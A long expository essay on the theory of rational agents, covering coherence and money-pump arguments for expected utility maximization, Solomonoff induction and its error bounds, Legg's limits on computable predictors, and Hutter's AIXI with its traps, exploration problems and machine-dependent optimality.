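John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, has argued on both sides of this dispute. He once held that incomplete preferences are harmless, and that an agent with gaps is like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, retract this with an example about themselves. They are sharing a pizza and will swap it for another only if both agree. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

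| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David have a mushroom pizza. If someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it. If they had anchovy and someone offered pepperoni, David would veto that. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if the offers come in this order, they are stuck with mushroom.

John and David can do better with a contract. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose that in every hundred pizzas, the contract turns ten mushrooms into anchovies and ten anchovies into pepperonis. They then get ten fewer mushrooms and ten more pepperonis, and each gains ten points. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that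 an agent with gaps of this kind has a reason to close them, and becomes a utility maximizer by doing so. They don't claim a rigorous proof, and they acknowledge that the argument assumes the members agree about which offers are likely.

Thornley replied in a comment under *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from the members' short-sighted use of the veto. If the committee knows the pepperoni offer is coming, it can accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni. Wentworth answered that agents in the real world usually don't know which offers are coming. Thornley responded by treating the anchovy as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, which the committee plans to accept, then taking the anchovy is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, compared with 1 and 2 for the mushroom. Both would vote for the anchovy at better odds, but John would object at worse odds. Staying with the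 mushroom would then not be a mistake by the committee's own standards, because one member prefers it to the gamble.

Thornley conceded in the same thread that an agent with gaps in its preferences has no reason to keep them, because closing a gap would not lead it to do anything it now considers worse. He called this a serious limitation that he did not yet know how to overcome. So the threat of losses does not force an agent to rank everything, but an agent with gaps may still close them. Whether it does probably depends on the process that shaped it, such as evolution or training, and can't be determined from money-pump arguments.

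### How much the losses matter

Bales thinks the argument about capable agents fails for other reasons. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, but he points out that nobody has found one for continuity. The closest thing involves someone so afraid of an outcome that she would pay a penny to remove any risk of it, whether 10% or one in a billion. This is odd, but it isn't a sure loss, because she gets something she wants each time she pays. An AI system that considered infinite suffering infinitely bad would behave the same way, and Bales does not think its designers would necessarily have removed the tendency.

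He also doubts that capable agents avoid every pattern that a trader could exploit. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. These preferences form a cycle, as in the fruit example, yet companies in highly competitive markets still make decisions by majority vote. To exploit the cycle, an outsider would have to know about it and control the right goods. The outsider could instead lie, make threats or use better information, which work just as well on people with consistent preferences. Consistency also takes computation, and that effort could go into learning how the stock market works. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation pushes capable systems towards maximizing expected utility, but not necessarily very far, and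 mostly in situations they often meet.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but expects that a machine much more intelligent than people would look coherent to them because they couldn't find its inconsistencies. This claim is more plausible than the original conclusion, but weaker. People would do well to assume that such a machine is coherent, as a beginner at chess does well to assume that a grandmaster makes no mistakes, but they would learn little from this about how the machine thinks.

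### The robot that only twitches

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that all behaviour maximizes expected utility if utility can depend on the whole history of what happens, contrary to what both sides have assumed so far. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, discusses Shah's example of a robot that only twitches. Suppose a Geiger counter drives the robot's motor at random, and the robot's first three movements are left, right, right. If that history has a utility of 1 and the other seven possible histories of three movements have a utility of 0, the robot has achieved the highest utility possible. A utility function can be constructed in the same way for a thousand movements, or for a rock.

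It also works for the woman with the fruit. As Bales points out, we can say that she values a banana at time 1 more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 more than a carrot at time 3. Her preferences then contain no cycle, and she got what she wanted for three pennies. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can reconcile any behaviour with the axioms, so we learn nothing about what an agent will do from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. If we limit the descriptions, we need to know what the agent cares about before we can call it inconsistent.

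Defenders of the theory reply that these are not the utility functions they have in mind. Yudkowsky's examples start by supposing that someone cares about fruit, or about saving lives. Fernandez accepts that every object maximizes some utility function, but argues that if something is worth modelling as a maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. Modelling the robot this way would be useless, because we would have to watch the twitches before we could write the function, and it would get longer with every movement. "Win the game" is a short description of what a chess engine maximizes, and it helps us predict moves in positions nobody has seen before. For example, if the opponent leaves a queen undefended, the engine will probably take it.

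Bales suggests that advanced AI systems may have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because complicated ones take too much computation. But simplicity is not quite enough to give the theory content. The simplest function gives every history a utility of 0, and all behaviour maximizes it. If the twitches came from a short program instead of a Geiger counter, "do what the program does" would also be a short utility function. The function must also concern a few features of the world, such as who wins the game, and rank some results above others. An agent that cares only about the food and money it ends up with, and prefers more money to less, does not maximize its utility if it pays to go round the fruit cycle.

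This restriction makes the theory informative, but facts about the agent, not the theorems, have to justify it. When developers train an AI system by rewarding results, such as games won, cycling through the same states tends to reduce its reward. That is some reason to expect the system to care about results. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah that there is pressure in this direction. The strength of this pressure depends on the training, so it is an empirical question.

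Bales wonders whether, once we know enough about a system's goals to make predictions with expected utility theory, knowing the goals will contribute more to those predictions than the theory does. This is true of the undefended queen, since anyone who knows that the engine is trying to win can predict the capture without calculating expected utilities. The theory becomes useful when the engine must choose between a safe draw and a risky attack. Then we need to know how good a draw is on a scale from losing to winning. We can measure this by finding the lowest chance of winning, with a loss otherwise, that the engine would accept in exchange for the draw.

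## Solomonoff induction: a prior over every computable hypothesis

Carnap's search for a single correct prior ended with a family of priors and no way to choose among them. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one prior for all prediction problems. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more weight to those with shorter programs. *Solomonoff induction* means using this prior with Bayes' rule to make predictions.

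Bits can encode any record, so we can take the data to be a string of bits. Imagine a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing. Instead of a program that someone wrote, we feed it coin flips. The *universal prior* of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A particular program of 10 bits has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰ of turning up in the first 10 flips, so

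M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program ends, for this purpose, at the last bit the machine reads before it has written all of x, so adding useless bits does not create a new program. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects the idea to two old maxims. Occam's razor favours simple explanations, and Epicurus' principle keeps every explanation that fits the observations.

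### One prediction

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101, and we want the probability that the next bit is 0. Infinitely many programs produce this string on a real universal machine, so to keep the arithmetic short, we use a toy machine on which only three do.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 8 | 32/8192 | 0 |
| Print 01 five times, then 1 forever | 12 | 2/8192 | 1 |
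| Copy the rest of the input to the output | 3 + 10 = 13 | 1/8192 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

The weights add up to M(x) = 35/8192. All the weight of the first program and half the weight of the third, the copying program, count toward a next bit of 0. M(x0), the prior of the data followed by a 0, is therefore 32.5/8192, and the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0)/M(x) = 32.5/35, or about 93%. If the next bit is 0, the second program drops out, and the copying program's weight halves because it needs one more bit of input to match the longer string. The probability that the following bit is 1 is then about 99%.

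The copying program corresponds to the hypothesis that the data are fair coin flips. Longer programs can turn random input into the flips of a biased coin, or into simulated weather. So the universal prior covers random sources as well as fixed patterns. We can also write it as a weighted average of probability distributions, one for each source. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) presents a theorem that the two constructions yield the same class of priors. Hutter gives each source the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

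Some programs print the data x and then halt, or loop forever without printing anything else. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to slightly less than 1. We can't leave these programs out, because no program can list exactly the ones that never stop printing. Solomonoff instead rescaled the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) mentions other ways to rescale them but describes his as the most attractive.

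### A bound on the total error

Suppose the data come from some computable source, and write μ(x) for the probability that its output begins with x. One term in the weighted average belongs to this source, and no term is negative, so for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

Mathematicians call this property *dominance*, and most of what is good about the universal prior follows from it.

The reason is easiest to see when the source is deterministic. Every prefix x of the true sequence then has μ(x) = 1, so M never gives a prefix a probability below 2^(−K(μ)). The probability M gives a prefix is the product of the probabilities it gives each bit in turn. Whenever M gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2, the product halves. If K(μ) is 1,000, this can happen at most 1,000 times, even in an infinite sequence.

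If the source involves chance, the best possible forecast is μ's own probability for the next bit, and M's error is its distance from that forecast. By dominance, the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) never exceeds K(μ) ln 2. This quantity is a sum with one term for each prediction, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error of that prediction. Therefore

expected total of squared errors ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ).

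Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) has K(μ) ln 2 on the right-hand side because it sums the errors over all possible next symbols. With two symbols, the errors are equal in size, so the total for one symbol is half as large.

For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such errors is below about 35,000, however long the sequence is. A sharper inequality in Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) implies that the chance of more than about 71,000 such errors is below 1%.

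These numbers are small compared with an infinite sequence, but not always compared with the data people have. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text. If the shortest program for a source takes up a megabyte, the bound on the total is about 2.8 million. We also can't tell from the bound when the errors will come. But no predictor could do much better overall. Any method of guessing gets half of the first 1,000 bits wrong, on average, across all the sequences that start with 1,000 arbitrary bits and continue with zeros.

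Good forecasts also lead to good decisions. Suppose each wrong decision brings a loss between 0 and 1, and someone who knows the 1,000-bit source expects a total loss of a million. Another of Hutter's inequalities implies that someone who relies on M instead expects to lose at most about 76,000 more.

The universal prior also improves on Carnap's rule for ravens. After 100 black ravens, Carnap's rule with λ = 2 gives a probability of only about 50% that the next 100 will all be black. If the number of ravens is unlimited, it gives a probability of zero that all future ravens will be black, no matter how many black ones have been seen. The universal prior gives "always black" a positive weight from the start, and the probability that all the remaining ravens are black approaches 1 as more black ravens are seen.

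The error bound assumes that the source is computable, and nobody knows whether nature is. Sterkenburg describes a second guarantee that doesn't require this. It uses *log loss*, which is −log₂ p bits when a forecaster gave probability p to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 therefore always loses one bit. The guarantee covers any computable forecasting method. For a weather model with a million-bit program, for example, the universal predictor's total loss exceeds the model's by at most about a million bits on every possible sequence. So even if no program can simulate the weather, the universal predictor eventually does about as well per forecast as the best program for predicting it.

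### The choice of machine

Programs have different lengths on different universal machines, so each machine has its own universal prior. If an interpreter of c bits lets machine U run programs written for machine V, then U's prior for any string is at least 2⁻ᶜ times V's. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that changing the machine therefore changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence by at most a constant. The underlying theorem about Kolmogorov complexity is not in doubt. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) reports on a project that used a proof-checking program to verify many properties of Kolmogorov complexity.

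The constant can be large enough to make the prior useless in practice. Suppose that on machine V, a program starting with 0 copies the rest of its input to the output. A program starting with 1 does nothing unless the next billion bits match a fixed password, after which V behaves like an ordinary universal machine. V is universal because it can run any program that comes with the password. But printing 01 forever takes more than a billion bits, while copying takes only one bit more than the data. Someone using V's prior could see 01 repeat a hundred million times and still give 0 and 1 almost equal probability of coming next. If the password were longer than all the data people will ever record, the prior would never be useful to them, even though it would satisfy every theorem above.

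Michael Timothy Bennett builds on this weakness in *The Wrong Razor* (2026), arguing that simplicity depends on the codebook in which an agent writes its hypotheses. For any finite list of hypotheses, he shows that every prior that gives each one a nonzero probability is a simplicity prior for some codebook, to within a factor of two. The codebook gives likely hypotheses short codewords. Someone who is 60% sure that the Moon is made of cheese can give that hypothesis a one-bit codeword, whose weight is 2⁻¹ = 0.5, and call it the simplest. A universal machine can have such a codebook built in, so "prefer simple hypotheses" rules out very little until someone chooses the machine.

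Bennett would replace simplicity with *weakness*, which Bennett (2023) had already contrasted with description length. The weakest correct description is the one that leaves open the largest set of further commitments, and he argues that the size of this set does not change when an agent recodes its hypotheses. He proves that choosing the weakest correct description is optimal if the requirements the agent has not yet met are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them does not change their probabilities. Exchangeability is also an assumption about the world, and someone who doubts it has no more reason to accept weakness than simplicity.

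Defenders of the universal prior had answered the general worry years earlier. Hutter (2006) argues that the constant has a reasonable size for reasonable machines. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that a short sequence can be lengthened by putting prior knowledge in front of it. If an interpreter is 10,000 bits long, changing the machine raises the bound on the total squared error by about 3,500. That could spoil every forecast from a few hundred observations, but it makes little difference to a predictor that has first processed an encyclopedia.

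This is a good answer for ordinary programming languages, but it doesn't deal with the password machine. That machine has to be excluded as not "reasonable", a term the theory doesn't define. Sterkenburg notes that the theorems give no reason to prefer one universal machine over another, so an argument for a natural one has to come from elsewhere. He also doubts that simplicity explains why the predictor succeeds, because its success follows from dominance, which holds for any set of positive weights. Hutter replies that the simplicity weights are nearly the best available, since any other computable set of weights lowers the error bound by at most a constant. That constant depends on how complex the other weights are, and it can again be large.

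The defence also applies only to prediction. AIXI uses the same kind of prior to choose actions, and a bad choice of machine can do more harm there.

### What a computer can learn to predict

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), that the problem of induction might count as solved if Solomonoff's model were computable. The model is only limit computable. As with Kolmogorov complexity, one can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, and the estimate of M(x) never falls. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, which rise at unknown rates, so more computation can make the ratio less accurate for a while. Anyone who needs a forecast has to stop computing at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and no longer has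 the guarantee.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so a cleverer algorithm would not help. Hilary Putnam made a similar argument against Carnap in 1963, and Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) turns it into a result about complexity. Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any string of bits and always returns a guess for the next bit. It *learns* a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

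For any predictor p, we can construct a sequence on which it always fails by making each bit the opposite of what p guesses from the bits before it. For example, suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now tied again, so the pattern repeats and produces the simple sequence 101010…. A predictor that recognized alternation would fail on some other sequence.

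The program for the sequence that p fails to learn is p plus a short loop that flips p's guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, this one must have a complexity above n, so p must have a complexity of at least about n. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits needs a program of at least about a million bits, even with unlimited computing power.

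Simple predictors can still learn some complicated sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is eventually all zeros, even if a million random bits come first. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high complexity.

Legg also proved that about n bits are enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. To predict the next bit, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed one bit more than the data. It then picks one whose output matches the data so far and predicts that program's next bit. After enough data, it is always right. The only long part of this predictor is the number h, which takes about n bits to write down and can't be computed for every n by any program. So a powerful predictor must have a long description, but that description can be a short procedure and one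 very informative number rather than a large collection of methods.

A second theorem, proved by Legg, applies to any system of mathematical proof that never proves anything false. There is some number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor that the proof was about. The program would need only the rules of the system and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about n, and for large n a program that short cannot print anything so complex. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of proof system and machine. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point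 become mainly experimental.

The claim about ideals stands, because Solomonoff's definition is still short and Legg's theorems apply only to predictors that a computer can run. But the theorems rule out one version of the claim about limited reasoners, in which a short program learns everything up to a high level of complexity. Legg draws a stronger conclusion, that elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction do not exist.

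But Legg's paper also shows that the sequences that require complex predictors are all extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, which probably includes any sequence that people could compute in practice. After n bits of data, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It then goes through the programs in a fixed order and predicts the next bit with the first one whose output matches the data. The predictor is too slow to use, since it needs about 10⁶⁰ steps by the hundredth bit.

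The flipping argument also works when time is limited. Flipping a guess takes almost no time, so the sequence that flips every guess of a time-limited predictor takes only slightly longer to compute than the guesses themselves, and the predictor always fails on it. A short theory of limited reasoning therefore can't guarantee success on every problem about as hard as the reasoner can handle. It must specify a class of problems and how to do well on them.

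The claim about actual systems is largely unaffected. Nobody thinks that a brain learns every sequence up to a million bits, and a system can follow a simple principle on the problems it encounters without being universal. For instance, researchers have trained neural networks to imitate a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction.

### No free lunch

People sometimes cite the *no-free-lunch theorems* as proof that a general method of learning is impossible. In their best-known form, these theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on average on unseen cases if every pattern the data could follow has equal weight. For strings of bits, the proof uses the same counting argument that gave the next raven a 1/2 chance of being black after 100 black ones. Whatever a predictor guesses for the next bit, exactly half of the strings that continue the data match the guess.

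Giving equal weight to all strings is the same as being certain that the data are fair coin flips, which no method can predict. The theorem does not apply to the universal prior because that prior weights strings unequally. Under equal weighting, a string of a million zeros has probability 2^(−1,000,000). If a 50-bit program prints zeros forever, the universal prior gives the same string a probability of at least 2^(−50).

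Sterkenburg takes the no-free-lunch theorems to show that every learning method needs assumptions that hold in some circumstances and fail in others. The universal prior assumes that a computable source, or at least some computable forecasting method, fits the data well. He argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that this assumption characterizes the method more than any preference for simplicity does. The assumption is very weak, and any predictor that a computer can run has to make a stronger one.

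This limits how much the ideal can help designers of learning systems. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and time limit. So the advice to approximate the ideal does not favour one method over another, and he thinks designers would do better to work out which assumptions their algorithms make and what kinds of data those assumptions suit.

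## AIXI: a definition of an optimal agent

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't affect the data it predicts, and it receives the correct answer after every prediction. Someone looking for work in a new city faces a harder problem, because she finds out only about the jobs she applies for, and taking one may permanently rule out others. In 2000, Hutter defined AIXI, an agent for problems of this kind, by combining Solomonoff's prior with the rule of maximizing expected value.

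In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) offers AIXI as a definition of the AI problem. He points out that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because the driving problem is hard even to define exactly.

### The equation

Write eₜ for the *percept* at step t, which is the observation oₜ and the reward rₜ together. Suppose the agent has reached step k and will run until step m. AIXI's next action is

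aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

Here Σ(eₖ) is the sum over all possible percepts at step k, max(aₖ₊₁) is the highest value over all possible actions at step k + 1, and argmax picks out the action with the highest value. The last factor is

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that answer the actions a₁…aₘ with the percepts e₁…eₘ.

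The equation is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with ξ. Each program q is a complete hypothesis about the environment. It reads the agent's actions one at a time and outputs a percept before reading the next. Its weight depends only on its length, as in Solomonoff's prior. The percepts before step k are already fixed, so a program that would have produced different ones adds nothing to the sum.

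The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last step. AIXI evaluates the sums and maxima backwards from that step, as minimax does in chess, but it takes a weighted average over the possible percepts where minimax takes the lowest value on the opponent's turns. At each step, it picks the action with the highest average total reward, given the best choices at all later steps.

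Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long, and one step remains. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. Rescaling multiplies the value of every action by the same number, so it doesn't affect which action AIXI chooses.

| Program | Weight | Reward for action a | Reward for action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
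| 5 bits | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected reward | | 0.40 | 0.44 |

AIXI chooses b, although the likelier program favours a. An agent that acted on the simplest explanation alone would choose a.

If two steps remain, AIXI learns which program is right from the first reward, because all four rewards are different. It can then choose a if the 3-bit program is right and b if the 5-bit program is right, so the expected reward from the second step is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, this would be only 0.44. The equation therefore accounts for the value of information without a separate rule for curiosity, because it maximizes over each action given the percepts that the agent will have seen by then.

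Someone still has to choose the universal machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the last step m. Hutter thought that only the choice of m was significantly arbitrary. An agent that looks one step ahead plays chess badly, because the reward for winning comes at the end. But an agent with no last step can also fail. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. If it has 110 days to live, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first. If it lives forever, it can always do better by putting off the holiday, so it never stops working and gets no reward.

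The usual remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks over time, such as 0.99ᵗ. This choice is arbitrary too, because with a factor of 0.99, rewards a thousand steps from now hardly matter. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and remarks that people rarely plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived.

### A measure of intelligence

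AIXI also led to a scale for ranking other agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from a definition in words, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν) over all computable environments ν.

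V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of the policy π in the environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. A policy scores well by earning a lot of reward in many environments, and simpler environments count for more.

This sum is the expected reward of π when the environment is drawn from AIXI's prior. AIXI maximizes that quantity by definition, so no policy can beat it. In the example above, choosing a scores 0.40 and choosing b scores 0.44, so AIXI chooses b. AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that it is intelligent. An argument that it is intelligent has to show that the sum is a good measure of intelligence.

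Legg and Hutter defend the weights by appealing to Occam's razor, which they take to be part of what people mean by rational thinking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal. Another objection is that the measure scores results without counting the resources used to achieve them. Pei Wang, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI would hardly qualify under this definition, since it has unlimited computation.

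An agent can also score highly without containing anything like the equation. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, with discounting, a lookup table can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. The table lists what AIXI would do after every possible history of up to k steps, and from then on the agent repeats one action. If k is large enough, the later rewards hardly count. The table is finite, so some program contains it, although this doesn't tell us how to find that program. Even a near-perfect score therefore wouldn't establish the claim about actual systems, which is about their internal structure. We also can't directly calculate a real agent's score, because *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that the measure is only computable in the limit.

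### What Hutter proved

The bounds on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor made it natural to hope for similar bounds on AIXI's mistakes. In his 2003 exposition, Hutter presents AIXI's universal optimality as a claim he expects to hold, not as a theorem. His partial result was that, in a computable environment, AIXI's predictions of the percepts that follow its own actions converge to the true probabilities as it acts.

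But an agent may accurately predict the results of the actions it takes and still know little about the ones it doesn't take. Suppose the same one of a million buttons always gives a reward, and the others never do. It takes about 20 bits to specify the button. A predictor that sees the right answer after each guess makes at most a few dozen mistakes, plus a constant that depends on the machine. An agent learns only that the button it pressed was wrong, so it may fail 999,999 times before it succeeds. In general, the number of mistakes can grow like 2ᴷ, where K is the complexity of the environment. Hutter points out that no agent could guarantee anything better without prior knowledge of the button, so this is not a weakness of AIXI in particular.

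Some weaker guarantees do hold. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If such a policy existed, its weighted average reward over all environments would be higher than AIXI's, which is impossible because AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition.

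The same reasoning limits how much another policy can gain under one program by earning less under another. In the table above, the 3-bit program has four times the weight of the 5-bit program. So a policy that earns 1 less than AIXI under the 5-bit program can earn at most 0.25 more under the 3-bit program. Choosing a instead of b earns 1 less under the 5-bit program and only 0.2 more under the 3-bit program.

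Hutter's other theorem concerns long-run reward. He proved that if some policy's average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of a class, then so does that of the policy with the highest expected reward over a weighted mixture of the class. This holds because the second policy's weighted total shortfall from the best possible reward can't exceed any other policy's. If the first policy's shortfall per step goes to zero in every environment, its weighted total per step does too. The second policy's total per step must then also go to zero, and so must its shortfall per step in each environment.

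This is a strong result for the classes it covers, which include slot machines with unknown odds, repeated games, prediction problems, and worlds with a fixed set of states where the agent can always get back to any state it has left. A designer only needs to know that a successful policy exists, not how it works. However, the agent in the theorem has a prior over that class alone, so each class has its own agent. For the theorem to cover AIXI, a single policy would have to succeed in every computable environment.

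### Traps and exploration

No policy can do that. Hutter gives the example of an agent with two buttons, whose first press permanently determines its rewards. In one environment, button 1 brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and button 0 brings nothing. In the other environment, the effects are reversed. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in before it chooses. Whichever button it presses, it gets no reward in one of the two environments. If it tosses a coin, it expects only half the possible reward in each.

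A *trap* is a situation that an agent can't escape and in which it does badly. Because of traps, later work often judged an agent only by what it could still achieve. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could obtain from the agent's current position. This definition allows for a single bad guess, but it is too lenient. As *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes, an agent that has fallen into a trap can satisfy it, since no policy would do much better from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and counts as optimal from then on.

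The standard is still hard to meet. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proved that no deterministic policy meets it in all computable environments if the discounting is computable. The 2019 paper describes an agent, Inq, that does meet the standard if it looks only a bounded number of steps ahead. The 2011 result doesn't apply to Inq because Inq sometimes explores at random. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI doesn't meet even a weaker standard, which requires only that the average shortfall over time go to zero.

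AIXI explores only when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. AIXI assigns 99% probability to hypotheses in which a new action leads to a trap with no reward, and 1% to hypotheses in which it gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The new action's expected reward is then 0.01 per step, so AIXI stays with the familiar one. It gets no evidence about the new action, and the 99% never changes. If the new action would in fact have given a reward of 1, AIXI misses half the available reward from then on.

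Avoiding untested actions can be reasonable, and most people rightly avoid eating unfamiliar mushrooms. An agent can be made to explore more, but only by overriding its own judgement of the risks. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* discusses BayesExp, a policy that meets the weaker standard through extra exploration, which requires taking actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent may keep its initial prejudices if it explores too little or walk into a trap if it tests everything, and which mistake is worse depends on the environment.

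### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter used this weakness to build a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy. For the policy "always press the left button", for example, they define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives no reward forever once the agent departs from it. They give this environment a weight of, say, 1/2, and the ordinary mixture a weight of 1/200. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps a weight above zero.

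If AIXI presses the right button, it can get a reward only if the ordinary mixture is correct, which has a probability of 1/101. The highest possible reward is 1, so pressing the right button is worth at most about 0.0099. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from the left button, it keeps pressing it. It never gets evidence against the threat, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts while it presses the left button. Leike and Hutter call such a prior *dogmatic*.

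The policy can be quite bad. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for this policy earns 1/3 per step, while guessing at random earns 1/2 on average. AIXI avoids this problem if it looks only one step ahead, because it then ignores any later punishment for deviating from the policy.

The password machine from the previous section eventually stops affecting predictions, because the data keep coming whatever the predictor does, but the effect of the dogmatic prior may never wear off. The machine behind the dogmatic prior is also less far-fetched. In this example it needs only about 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program, while the password machine needs a billion. If the policy is simple, an ordinary machine also needs only a short interpreter to run this machine's programs. So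 we can't exclude it by requiring reasonable machines to have short interpreters for one another, which is how Hutter defended the universal prior in prediction. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural, but they add that measuring interpreters against a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of that reference machine. They also report that Markus Müller tried and failed to find a natural one. He looked for a stable set of probabilities for machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists.

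The Legg-Hutter measure has the same problem. An AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum for some choice of machine.

Pareto optimality turned out to be an even weaker guarantee, since every policy has it, including one that always takes the same action. A policy A is Pareto optimal if no policy B does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If B does better than A in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes A's action, and 0 to an agent that takes any other. A does better than B there. This environment is computable even if neither policy is, because its program needs to store only one history and one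 action.

Leike and Hutter conclude that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This is a considerable retreat from Hutter's 2003 claim that the model depended only slightly on the machine. AIXI is still optimal in the sense that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes. Other agents may do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior.

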